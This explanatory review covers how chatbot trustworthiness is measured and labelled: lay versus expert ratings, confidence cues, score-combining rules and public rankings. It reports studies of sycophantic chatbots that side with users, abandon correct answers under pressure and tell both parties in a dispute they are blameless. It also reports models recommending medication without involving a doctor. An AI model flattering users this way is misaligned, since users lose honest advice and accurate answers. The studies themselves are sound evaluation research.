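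Most participants knew little about the subjects of the multiple-choice questions, some of which were at a professional level. After seeing the model's answer, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right 39 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent overall, so they had some sense of which answers were wrong. But the answers they gave instead were right only 33 percent of the time.

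In the YouGov experiment, which used three everyday topics, ratings differed even less between correct and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues report that people rated correct answers only 0.16 standard deviations higher for accuracy than wrong ones. If the ratings roughly followed bell curves, someone who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than someone who saw a wrong one about 55 percent of the time. For trust, the difference was 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 52 percent of the time.

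Some of the errors were serious. The wrong answer about the snake plant recommended watering it every day, although its soil should dry out between waterings. The wrong answer about the blood-pressure drug gave a starting dose five times the correct one. Trust in right and wrong answers differed sharply only after the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. The difference then grew to 1.94 standard deviations, or about 91 percent by the same calculation.

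### Fluency, length and confidence

Raters who can't check an answer have to judge it by something else. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe information that is easy to read and understand. They connect this with the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the scores for individual qualities. A rater who enjoys a clear, well-organised answer may therefore rate its accuracy highly without checking any facts.

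Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used Likert ratings to judge whether AI answers were correct and complete. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), survey respondents said they trusted AI's health answers more because the answers were simple, clearly structured and objective in tone. Some respondents' ratings also depended partly on whether they were already inclined to trust AI or people, regardless of what the answer said.

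Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length in a second set of experiments with 179 people. They had the models explain their answers at length, briefly or not at all. GPT-3.5's replies typically had 115 words with a long explanation, 34 with a short one and about nine with none. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

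The models' answers were also worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people were more confident in answers that sounded surer. The researchers chose this wording without regard to the model's actual confidence, so it wasn't a reliable guide to whether an answer was right. A chatbot whose answers always sound sure could therefore get higher accuracy ratings than an equally accurate one whose answers express doubt.

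### Factuality indicators

A factuality indicator is a sign on the screen meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. Warren and colleagues tested five designs. Three showed the chatbot's confidence below the answer, as a label ("high" or "low"), as a percentage (85% or 30%) or in a separate chat bubble. The fourth showed icons of sources, and the fifth combined these icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a statement that plant experts agree.

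The researchers set the confidence indicator to high or low at random, so it was unrelated to whether the answer was right. It still affected accuracy ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did.

| Among participants who saw a confidence indicator | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| High confidence | 3.77 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 |
| Correct answer | 3.77 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 |

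The choice of design made little difference. Before participants learned which answers were correct, they trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but no two designs differed significantly in rated accuracy. Topic affected trust more than correctness did. Trust was 0.25 standard deviations higher for gardening answers than for medical ones, about three times the difference between right and wrong answers. This caution about medical advice is reasonable, but it is another reason a comparison can mislead when chatbots are rated on different mixes of topics.

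Interviews with eight AI users suggest that a percentage can also mean different things to different people. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was correct. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview.

Random indicators can show how people react to a sign of confidence, but not whether an accurate one would help them. Steyvers and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though, since they could recognise a doubtful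 answer but still didn't know the right one.

### Agreement and flattery

Raters may also reward a chatbot for taking their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either supported the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

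The table shows how much higher participants rated the sycophantic replies. They rated quality and willingness to return on seven-point scales and trust on a scale from 0 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality | Trust in ability | Moral trust | Willingness to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, AI reply | 804 | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +0.90 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
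| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

In percentage terms, Cheng and colleagues also report that quality ratings were 9 to 15 percent higher. An earlier version of the paper covered only two of the experiments and gave a figure of 9 percent for both. Trust was 6 to 9 percent higher in the first and third experiments. The differences are only about half a point to a point, but gaps of that size could easily change the order of chatbots in a ranking.

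Sycophantic replies also made participants more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75 percent after a critical one. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so asking raters about fairness might not have exposed the sycophancy.

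The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence than the live chat that bad advice gets higher ratings, because the forum's verdict gives an outside standard, even if it reflects the views of one online community. The live chat has no such standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that they instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The critical version therefore condemned people whatever they had done, and some of them may have had good reason to rate it low.

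The experiment with labels shows that raters' beliefs about who wrote a reply affected their ratings. Participants rated the same AI-written reply 0.64 points higher for quality and 1.09 points higher for moral trustworthiness when they believed a person had written it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a critical chatbot with an ordinary one. They created four versions of GPT-5.4 mini by changing its instructions. The baseline had no special instructions. The objective version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic version supported the user and disagreed very gently, and the hard-sycophantic version agreed even when the user was wrong.

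Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions and then rated it on five-point scales. One of the questions was whether a four-day working week should become standard. The researchers also tested each version's accuracy on two sets of questions. The model simply answered the first set, while in the second a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

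| Version | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The objective version resisted pressure best but scored lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average trust rating was 3.73, compared with 4.26 for the baseline, so a publisher who ranked the two by trust would put the less dependable baseline first.

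But the participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy tests, so they didn't knowingly choose a less accurate chatbot. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, and participants may have disliked only the tone. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between the four versions of the chatbot. So the version people found less satisfying to talk to helped about as much as the others, at least with short emails.

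Ratings do not keep rising with flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Affirmative replies mildly supported the user, and hyper-sycophantic ones glorified them. The study collected 1,003 valid responses, about half for each kind of conflict, and measured trust and perceived competence with three items each, all on seven-point scales.

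Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for the two most flattering levels. Warmth also tended to peak at the affirmative level, except in personal relationship conflicts, where it rose again for the most extreme flattery. A rough calculation from the paper's test results suggests that the level of flattery accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how sycophantic people found the replies, but only about 3 percent of the variation in trust.

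This fits the other two studies. Cheng and colleagues compared support with outright disapproval, and Yu and Rau's participants also trusted critical replies less than mildly supportive ones. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the baseline and the two sycophantic versions. Raters may therefore penalise a chatbot that gushes but reward one that quietly takes their side. The quiet kind is common, since Cheng and colleagues found that AI affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did across 11 models.

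### Asking raters to look for problems

A publisher might hope to get more critical ratings by asking people to look for faults. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses (*How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*). Participants held 551 conversations on topics they chose and could flag anything that seemed wrong.

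Participants who searched a chatbot for problems often failed to find the ones they expected. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found any problems. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag problems. The researchers think participants relied on surface cues, especially how well the chatbot performed and how useful it seemed. Some of this increase in trust may have come from spending time with a helpful chatbot rather than from searching for faults.

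Finding no fault in a chatbot is good evidence that it has none only if the search would probably have revealed one. Suppose a chatbot has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden bias. If an amateur's search would reveal the bias only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing raises the chance that the chatbot is unbiased from 50 to 53 percent. If a specialist's search would reveal it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing raises the chance to 83 percent. In the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*, Tolsdorf explains that ordinary users lack effective ways to test a model systematically, particularly for subtle harms such as implicit bias. Their failure to find a fault should therefore count for much less than a specialist's.

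### Lay and expert judgments of medical answers

Expertise can matter a lot when people rate medical answers. Shekar and colleagues asked physicians to assess GPT-3's answers and had laypeople rate them alongside doctors' answers. The laypeople couldn't reliably tell which answers came from AI. They rated even the AI answers that physicians had considered inaccurate about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but readers still need to recognise the ones that remain.

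In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated newer chatbots' answers to questions like those patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between chatbots, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy, completeness and conveying the right urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably and gave them similar scores.

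Lay and expert ratings were sometimes related. Laypeople trusted Google Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. They found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand, perhaps because those answers contained more detail. With so few raters, these patterns are only suggestive, but they give publishers a reason to keep clarity and accuracy scores separate, since a chatbot could improve its clarity score by leaving out a warning that a patient needs.

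A publisher should also hide the source of each answer from experts, since physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study marked down answers they knew came from AI.

### Whether the rated answers resemble the ones readers get

A rating can also mislead readers whose questions are harder than those in the test. In the constructed example, workers gave a 4 or 5 to 81 percent of the correct answers and 64 percent of the wrong ones. We assume they would rate the same way if the chatbot were right more or less often.

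| Share of all answers that are correct | Share rated 4 or 5 | Share correct among those rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 92% |
| 65% | 75% | 70% |
| 40% | 71% | 46% |

Highly rated answers are correct 92 percent of the time on easy questions and less than half the time on hard ones. The share of high ratings falls only from 79 percent to 71, so a reader who saw that share alone would have little idea how much less accurate the answers were. The publisher has to check the ratings against correct answers separately for each kind of question, because a result from trivia can't establish how often highly rated answers about tax law are right.

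A chatbot's accuracy in a conversation can also differ from its accuracy on single answers. Naveed and Fain's four versions were almost equally accurate when nobody argued with them, but under pressure their accuracy ranged from 9 to 82 percent. If raters had seen only the answers to neutral questions, even perfect judges of accuracy would have scored all four about the same, and a reader who tends to argue would have had no warning about the hard-sycophantic version.

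### What people can judge for themselves

Ratings are still useful, because no expert knows better than the user whether an explanation is confusing or a chatbot's reply feels insulting. Elangovan and colleagues consider ratings necessary for subjective qualities such as readability. Naveed and Fain's participants may have identified a real fault in the objective version, which a developer could fix by changing its tone without making it less accurate.

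Laypeople can also recognise flattery when asked about it directly. Yu and Rau used six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective", and the scores rose as the replies became more flattering. The statements formed a consistent scale, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94. However, the participants were reading about other people's conflicts, and they might have been less critical of flattery aimed at themselves.

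People may also notice that an adviser is unreliable after using it for a while. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares helpful AI advisers with ones that gave mixed advice. In a survey at the end of the experiment, participants rated the helpful ones 5.4 on average for reliability and the mixed ones 4.0. The gap in likeability was much smaller, at 5.3 against 4.9. A publisher who wants to measure reliability should therefore ask about it directly instead of asking how much people like the chatbot.

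Users know whether they feel helped, but they may be wrong about whether a chatbot saved them time or improved their work. Elangovan and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu, although they were much faster and made fewer mistakes with a one-level menu. To find out whether a chatbot helps people write emails, a publisher could time them and have the emails graded by someone who doesn't know which chatbot each person used.

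Better tools can also improve judgments of accuracy. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI answer, though they still sometimes relied on wrong ones. In another study they cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people less likely to accept errors but more likely to reject correct answers. A publisher testing such a tool therefore has to count both the errors people accept and the correct answers they reject.

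Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into separate facts and checking each one. The wrong answer about the blood-pressure drug contains a starting dose, a usual dose, a maximum dose and advice to consult a professional. A checker with a reliable reference could mark the three doses as wrong and the advice as sound, for a score of one out of four. Because the checker judges one fact at a time, a pleasant style affects the result less. But the method can't measure how well the parts of an answer fit together, and a simple count gives the same weight to a dangerous dose and a trivial slip.

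| Quality | What lay ratings can show | What else a publisher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether people like the raters found the answer easy to follow | A comprehension test, if a misunderstanding could be harmful |
| Respect and warmth | How the chatbot made people feel | Nothing more for the feeling itself |
| Usefulness | Whether people felt helped | Time taken, errors made or quality of the finished work |
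| Accuracy | Whether the answer seemed correct | Checks by experts or against reliable sources |
| Completeness | Whether people thought anything was missing | An expert's list of what the answer should include |
| Independence from the user's views | Whether the flattery was obvious | Tests in which the user is wrong or pushes back |
| Freedom from bias and harm | Problems that people happened to notice | A systematic search by specialists |

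Personal advice is the hardest case because there may be no correct answer to check against. Cheng and colleagues used the verdict of people outside the dispute, which at least doesn't depend on whether the user liked the reply. A publisher could run a similar check by giving a chatbot each side's account of the same conflict in separate conversations. Naveed and Fain ran this test on 1,591 pairs of accounts. The objective version told both sides they were not at fault in 19 percent of the pairs, the baseline in 25 percent and the hard-sycophantic version in 63 percent. In those pairs, each user would have seen only the reply that took their side.

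## Combining several ratings into one trust summary

A publisher that rates accuracy, privacy and other qualities separately has several scores for each chatbot, but many readers want a single label. To produce one, the publisher needs a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can affect which chatbot ranks first.

### Averages, worst scores and minimums

In a hypothetical example, three chatbots have scores from 0 to 100 on four qualities. Higher scores are better, so a high privacy score means the chatbot protects users' information.

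| | Chatbot P | Chatbot Q | Chatbot R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 95 | 70 | 55 |
| Usefulness | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| Accuracy | 85 | 70 | 88 |
| Privacy | 30 | 70 | 64 |
| Plain average | 75 | 70 | 68 |
| Weighted average (privacy 50%, accuracy 30%, the others 10% each) | 59.0 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| Worst score | 30 | 70 | 55 |
| Minimums of 80 for accuracy and 60 for privacy | Fails | Fails | Passes |

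P has the highest plain average, Q has the best worst score, and only R meets both minimums.

A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. The weights determine how many points on one quality make up for a point lost on another. In a plain average, where all weights are equal, one extra point of politeness makes up for one lost point of privacy. P scores 40 points lower than Q on privacy, but 25 higher on politeness, 20 higher on usefulness and 15 higher on accuracy, so its plain average is 5 points higher. P would still be ahead with a privacy score of 11. If the other three qualities share the remaining weight equally, Q overtakes P only when privacy has more than a third of the total weight.

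A worst-score rule summarizes each chatbot by its lowest score, so a high score for politeness can't offset a low one for privacy. But the result depends on a single score, which may be low by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 70 on every quality and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The lowest of four independent measurements would be about 65 on average, and the lowest of ten about 62, so testing more qualities would make the same chatbot look worse.

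Minimum thresholds suit requirements that nothing else can make up for, such as not revealing a user's medical history. Their weakness is that a small error in a score can change whether a chatbot passes. With the same standard error, a chatbot whose true privacy score is 62 would miss the minimum of 60 in about a third of tests. A publisher can also combine rules, for example by ranking only the chatbots that meet the minimums.

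A profile keeps the scores separate. P's privacy score of 30 stays visible, and someone who only wants help with a poem can ignore it. But readers have to compare twelve numbers instead of three, and the publisher no longer tells them which chatbot to prefer.

Real labels can hide low scores too. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives 17 AI models a grade from A to D, and each model's total matches the rounded average of three scores out of 100. DeepSeek V4 Flash has scores of 48, 96 and 68, which average 71 and earn a B, or "Good". A score of 48 on its own would be a D, or "Poor". Four of the models with a B have a score below 50. The only model with a C, Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, has no score below 50, so ranking the models by their lowest score would put it above all four.

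### Labels that depend on the user's priorities

Readers care about different things, so no single set of weights suits everyone. *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings* (Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) proposes giving different users different labels for the same chatbot. The method is meant for a neutral party that can't change the chatbot or see its training data. It covers bias, abusive language, overly complex conversation and leaks of users' information.

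Automatic checkers first rate each issue as low, medium or high risk. Users then rank the issues by importance. With four issues, the weight is 4 minus the rank, so the most important issue gets 3 and the least important gets 0. The researchers give this example:

| Issue | Risk | User's rank | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Low | 1 | 3 |
| Abusive language | Medium | 2 | 2 |
| Complexity | Medium | 3 | 1 |
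| Information leakage | High | 4 | 0 |

The next step is to add up the weights for each level of risk. Low gets 3, medium gets 2 + 1 = 3, and high gets 0. Srivastava and colleagues chose to break ties pessimistically, so the chatbot's overall risk is medium. An optimistic rule would make it low.

The chatbot has a high risk of leakage, but this user ranked leakage last, so the label would be the same if the chatbot never leaked anything. If the user ranked leakage first and kept the other issues in the same order, high would get 3, low 2 and medium 1, and the label would change to high.

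The overall rating can be "low" even when a user's second most important issue is high risk. If abusive language were high risk and everything else low, low would outscore high by 4 to 2. The method works like a vote between levels, so several minor problems can outweigh a serious one. A publisher could prevent this by never giving an overall rating of "low" to a chatbot with a high risk on any issue.

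The researchers tried the method on four collections of conversations, used as stand-ins for chatbots. One came from a company's human resources bot. The checkers rated it low for bias and abuse, medium for complexity and high for leakage. Its overall rating was high for privacy-minded users but low for the other three types of user. One of those low ratings doesn't follow from the worked example. For users who care most about conversation style, medium and low should tie at 3 points each, so the pessimistic rule should make the result medium.

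No people rated the conversations, so the labels were only as accurate as the checkers. The abuse checker scored an employee's question about setting up Lotus Notes 0.5 out of 1, apparently because the employee had typed "hoe" instead of "how". To measure leakage, the researchers added ten secrets to three of the collections, trained a small separate model on each, and counted the rounds of training before the model leaked the secrets. They assigned a higher risk when this took longer, which seems backwards. They couldn't run the test on the fourth collection, which came from a technical support chatroom, so they assumed a medium risk.

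People's opinions affected the labels only through the ranking of issues. The researchers surveyed 51 people, of whom two-thirds were casual chatbot users and a quarter were chatbot or language researchers. Leakage was the top concern for 43 percent and complexity for 31 percent. More than half agreed with the ranking the researchers proposed for each type of user. But leakage came last in the rankings for three of the four types, so the most common top concern had no effect on most of the labels. Some respondents also wanted the method to cover accuracy and usefulness, which it left out.

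### Four public summaries in 2026

Ordinary readers can now consult several published summaries. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes a leaderboard based on people's choices between two chatbots. YouGov surveys people about the AI tools they have used. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents an "AI Nutrition Label" based on simulated conversations. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact checks chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions, as it explains in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

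| Summary | Who or what judges | What they judge | How the results are combined | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | People in the UK and US who have just talked to two unnamed models | Which model was better overall and on four qualities, with ties allowed | A statistical model turns the choices into a ranking for each question | 95% intervals, and ranks grouped into tiers |
| YouGov satisfaction | Current and former users of each tool | Whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied | Share satisfied minus share dissatisfied | No margins of error in press reports of the scores |
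| ImpactBench label | An AI judge, with experts checking samples | Whether a helpful or harmful behaviour occurred | A grade for each category of behaviour | Resampling checks described with the method |
| Full Fact | Fact checkers | Whether answers meet five criteria, such as factuality and timeliness | The report's introduction describes strengths and weaknesses in words | Repeated questions show how much answers vary |

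HUMAINE and YouGov collect opinions, while ImpactBench and Full Fact test behaviour.

### HUMAINE

HUMAINE participants choose a topic and send the same messages to both models for at least three turns. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, analyse the choices with an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties:

probability of choosing the first model = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν).

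Here η is the first model's advantage and ν measures how readily people call a tie. If η is 0.5 and ν is 0.25, the first model wins 66 percent of the time, loses 24 percent and ties 10 percent. A model's published score is the number of points it would be expected to earn from meeting every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The researchers weight the results to match the population's age, ethnicity and politics.

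The overall result doesn't need weights for the four qualities, because participants pick an overall winner separately. Each participant decides how much trust matters compared with style, but readers can't see those decisions.

Participants called 65 percent of comparisons a tie on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", but only 10 percent a tie overall. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations seldom test a chatbot's ethics or safety, or that the models may have become similar in this respect. Either way, a high overall rank mostly reflects other qualities, so a publisher shouldn't present it as a trust rating.

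Separate rankings can reveal a model's weaknesses. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it conversed but twelfth for trust, and first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. But the scores for each quality are less informative than they look, because raters may not have judged the qualities separately. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65 percent of the variation across the five questions, which suggests that participants' general impression shaped most of their replies.

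Prolific also has an experimental ranking that removes the estimated advantage models gain from flattery, length and unfounded confidence. Its correlation with the ordinary ranking is 0.99, so the overall order hardly changes, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from fifth place to tenth.

### YouGov's scores

*Which AI tool are users most satisfied with?* (Sellers, 2026) reports YouGov's satisfaction scores for the UK from March to July 2026. Claude had 56.2, Gemini 46.5 and ChatGPT 46.0. These are net scores, the percentage of users who were satisfied minus the percentage who were dissatisfied. A score of 46 could therefore come from 73 percent satisfied and 27 percent dissatisfied, or from 46 percent satisfied and everyone else neutral.

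Gemini's half-point lead over ChatGPT is probably too small to mean much. If 65 percent of a tool's users are satisfied and 19 percent dissatisfied, a survey of 1,000 of them has a margin of error of about 5 points.

The scores combine current and former users, and the proportion of each greatly affects the result. DeepSeek scored highest among current users, at 77.2, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT. Former users gave DeepSeek 14.7 and ChatGPT 2.9. DeepSeek was ahead in both groups, yet its combined score was 35.1, almost 11 points below ChatGPT's. If YouGov simply pooled the two groups, the scores imply that about two-thirds of DeepSeek's respondents were former users, compared with about one-third of ChatGPT's. Giving the groups equal weight would put DeepSeek ahead by 46 to 35. Equal weight isn't clearly better, though, because the large share of people who left may itself be evidence about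 the tool.

YouGov's other questions produce different winners. In *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), 30.0 percent of AI users preferred ChatGPT and 4.3 percent preferred Claude. YouGov also asked which tools provide "accurate or inaccurate information" and subtracted the share answering "inaccurate" from the share answering "accurate". ChatGPT scored 7.3 and Claude 1.9, but these scores included people who had never heard of the tool. Among those who had, Claude scored 5.2, and by the same calculation ChatGPT would score about 7.9. Much of the gap in perceived accuracy therefore arose because more people had heard of ChatGPT. YouGov gives sample sizes for these rankings but no margins of error.

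Rankings also depend on the country and the survey. Apple Intelligence ranked eighth for satisfaction in the UK, with 32.4, but second in the US, with 57.7, according to Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*. Claude came first in both countries. In another American survey, the American Customer Satisfaction Index converted answers from 2,711 adults to a scale from 0 to 100 (*As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction*, 2026). Gemini came first with 76, followed by Microsoft's Copilot with 74 and Claude and ChatGPT with 73 each, according to McIntyre's *Gemini Tops Co-Pilot and ChatGPT In Large Survey* (2026). A publisher could truthfully advertise either Claude or Gemini as the winner of a satisfaction survey.

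### The ImpactBench label

In ImpactBench, one AI model plays the user, a teenager or an adult who puts pressure on the chatbot over several turns, and another AI model judges the conversation. The first release tested ten models on 809 behaviours in six scenarios each, for a total of 48,540 conversations. A model passes a test if it shows a helpful behaviour, such as encouraging healthy coping, or avoids a harmful one.

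The researchers report helpful and harmful behaviour separately because a chatbot can show both in the same conversation. On physical health, the models passed 72.9 percent of the tests for helpful behaviour but only 34.9 percent of those for harmful behaviour, largely because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a doctor. An average of 54 percent would hide the difference. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the pass rates don't show how often the models cause problems in everyday use.

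Averaging would also weight helpfulness and harm avoidance in a way nobody chose. The collection has 460 helpful behaviours and 349 harmful ones, so counting every test equally would give helpfulness 57 percent of the weight. But scores that vary more between models have more influence on a ranking. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found a gap between the best and worst models of 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for helpfulness. Scores for avoiding harm could therefore still determine much of the ranking.

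MIT Media Lab states that ImpactBench does not impose a single weighting or name a best model, but the paper's picture of the website includes a list of models ranked by combined results. Readers in a hurry may well look at that list first. To check the results, the researchers resampled them 10,000 times and changed the weights, and some neighbouring models swapped places.

The AI judge also adds uncertainty. When it judged the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict all three times in 82.5 percent of cases. The majority view of an outside panel matched the judge's verdict in 83.3 percent of cases, but the panel's members often disagreed with each other. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour. Whether a chatbot "supported the user's agency" is partly a matter of opinion, even in a controlled test.

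### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the team assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and doubts, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated figures as current, and others gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout it. A user in Scotland could easily find such an answer clear and trustworthy, so a satisfaction survey might never record the error.

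Asking the same 22 questions every day shows whether a chatbot answers consistently, but it doesn't make those questions representative of everything people ask. If a chatbot answered 20 of 22 randomly chosen questions correctly, Wilson's method would give a range from 72 to 97 percent for its true accuracy. Full Fact chose its questions deliberately, so even that range wouldn't apply to other subjects.

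### Keeping opinions and tests apart

Averaging a satisfaction score with a test result can mislead readers because the two measure different things. If a chatbot scores 90 for satisfaction and 50 for accuracy, the average of 70 suggests moderate trustworthiness and hides the fact that people like a chatbot that is wrong half the time. Prolific avoids combining them by running a separate leaderboard for behaviour, with 904 scenarios that test qualities such as honesty and safety under pressure.

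Srivastava and colleagues' method suggests a sensible approach in which tests supply the scores and readers decide how much each one matters. The publisher would still need to set minimums for dangers that readers may not know about. For example, someone who ranks privacy last may not realise that the chatbot could reveal their address.

### How people read labels

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. They eased worries about privacy and data protection, but concerns about how well the AI performed were harder to address. The study didn't test whether people trusted good systems more than bad ones, so the labels may have raised trust without helping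 people judge the systems.

Readers can also draw conclusions that a rating doesn't support. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* took YouGov's satisfaction scores as support for the idea that Claude gives "more usable results", although YouGov hadn't examined any results. Sellers suggested the scores could help insurance brokers choose a model, but warned that consumer satisfaction is a poor substitute for checks on security and regulation.

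MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* page warns that its scores don't predict what will happen for every person or conversation, but such warnings are easy to miss. Unlike a food label, which lists what is in the packet, a chatbot's label summarises how the chatbot behaved in earlier tests, and the company may have updated the chatbot since. A publisher can check whether readers understand this by showing them a label and asking what it means. For chatbot P, the publisher could show some readers the average of 75 and others all four scores, then ask whether they would share their medical history with the chatbot and compare the two groups' answers.

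People also care which organisations develop and run AI. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: A Global Study* (2023), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents had the most confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest, and the least in governments and companies. This suggests that a university's label would reassure more people than a company's own, although the question wasn't about certifying chatbots.

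Full Fact argues that AI companies "should not be marking their own homework" and reports that the head of Microsoft AI also favours outside auditors. But outside evaluators are seldom fully independent. University researchers lead ImpactBench, but Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it, and its label page features Google's Gemini. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* presents HUMAINE as a service for AI developers, among others, and those developers are potential customers for Prolific's participant pool. Neither connection shows that the scores are biased, but a publisher should print such connections next to the label so that readers can consider them.
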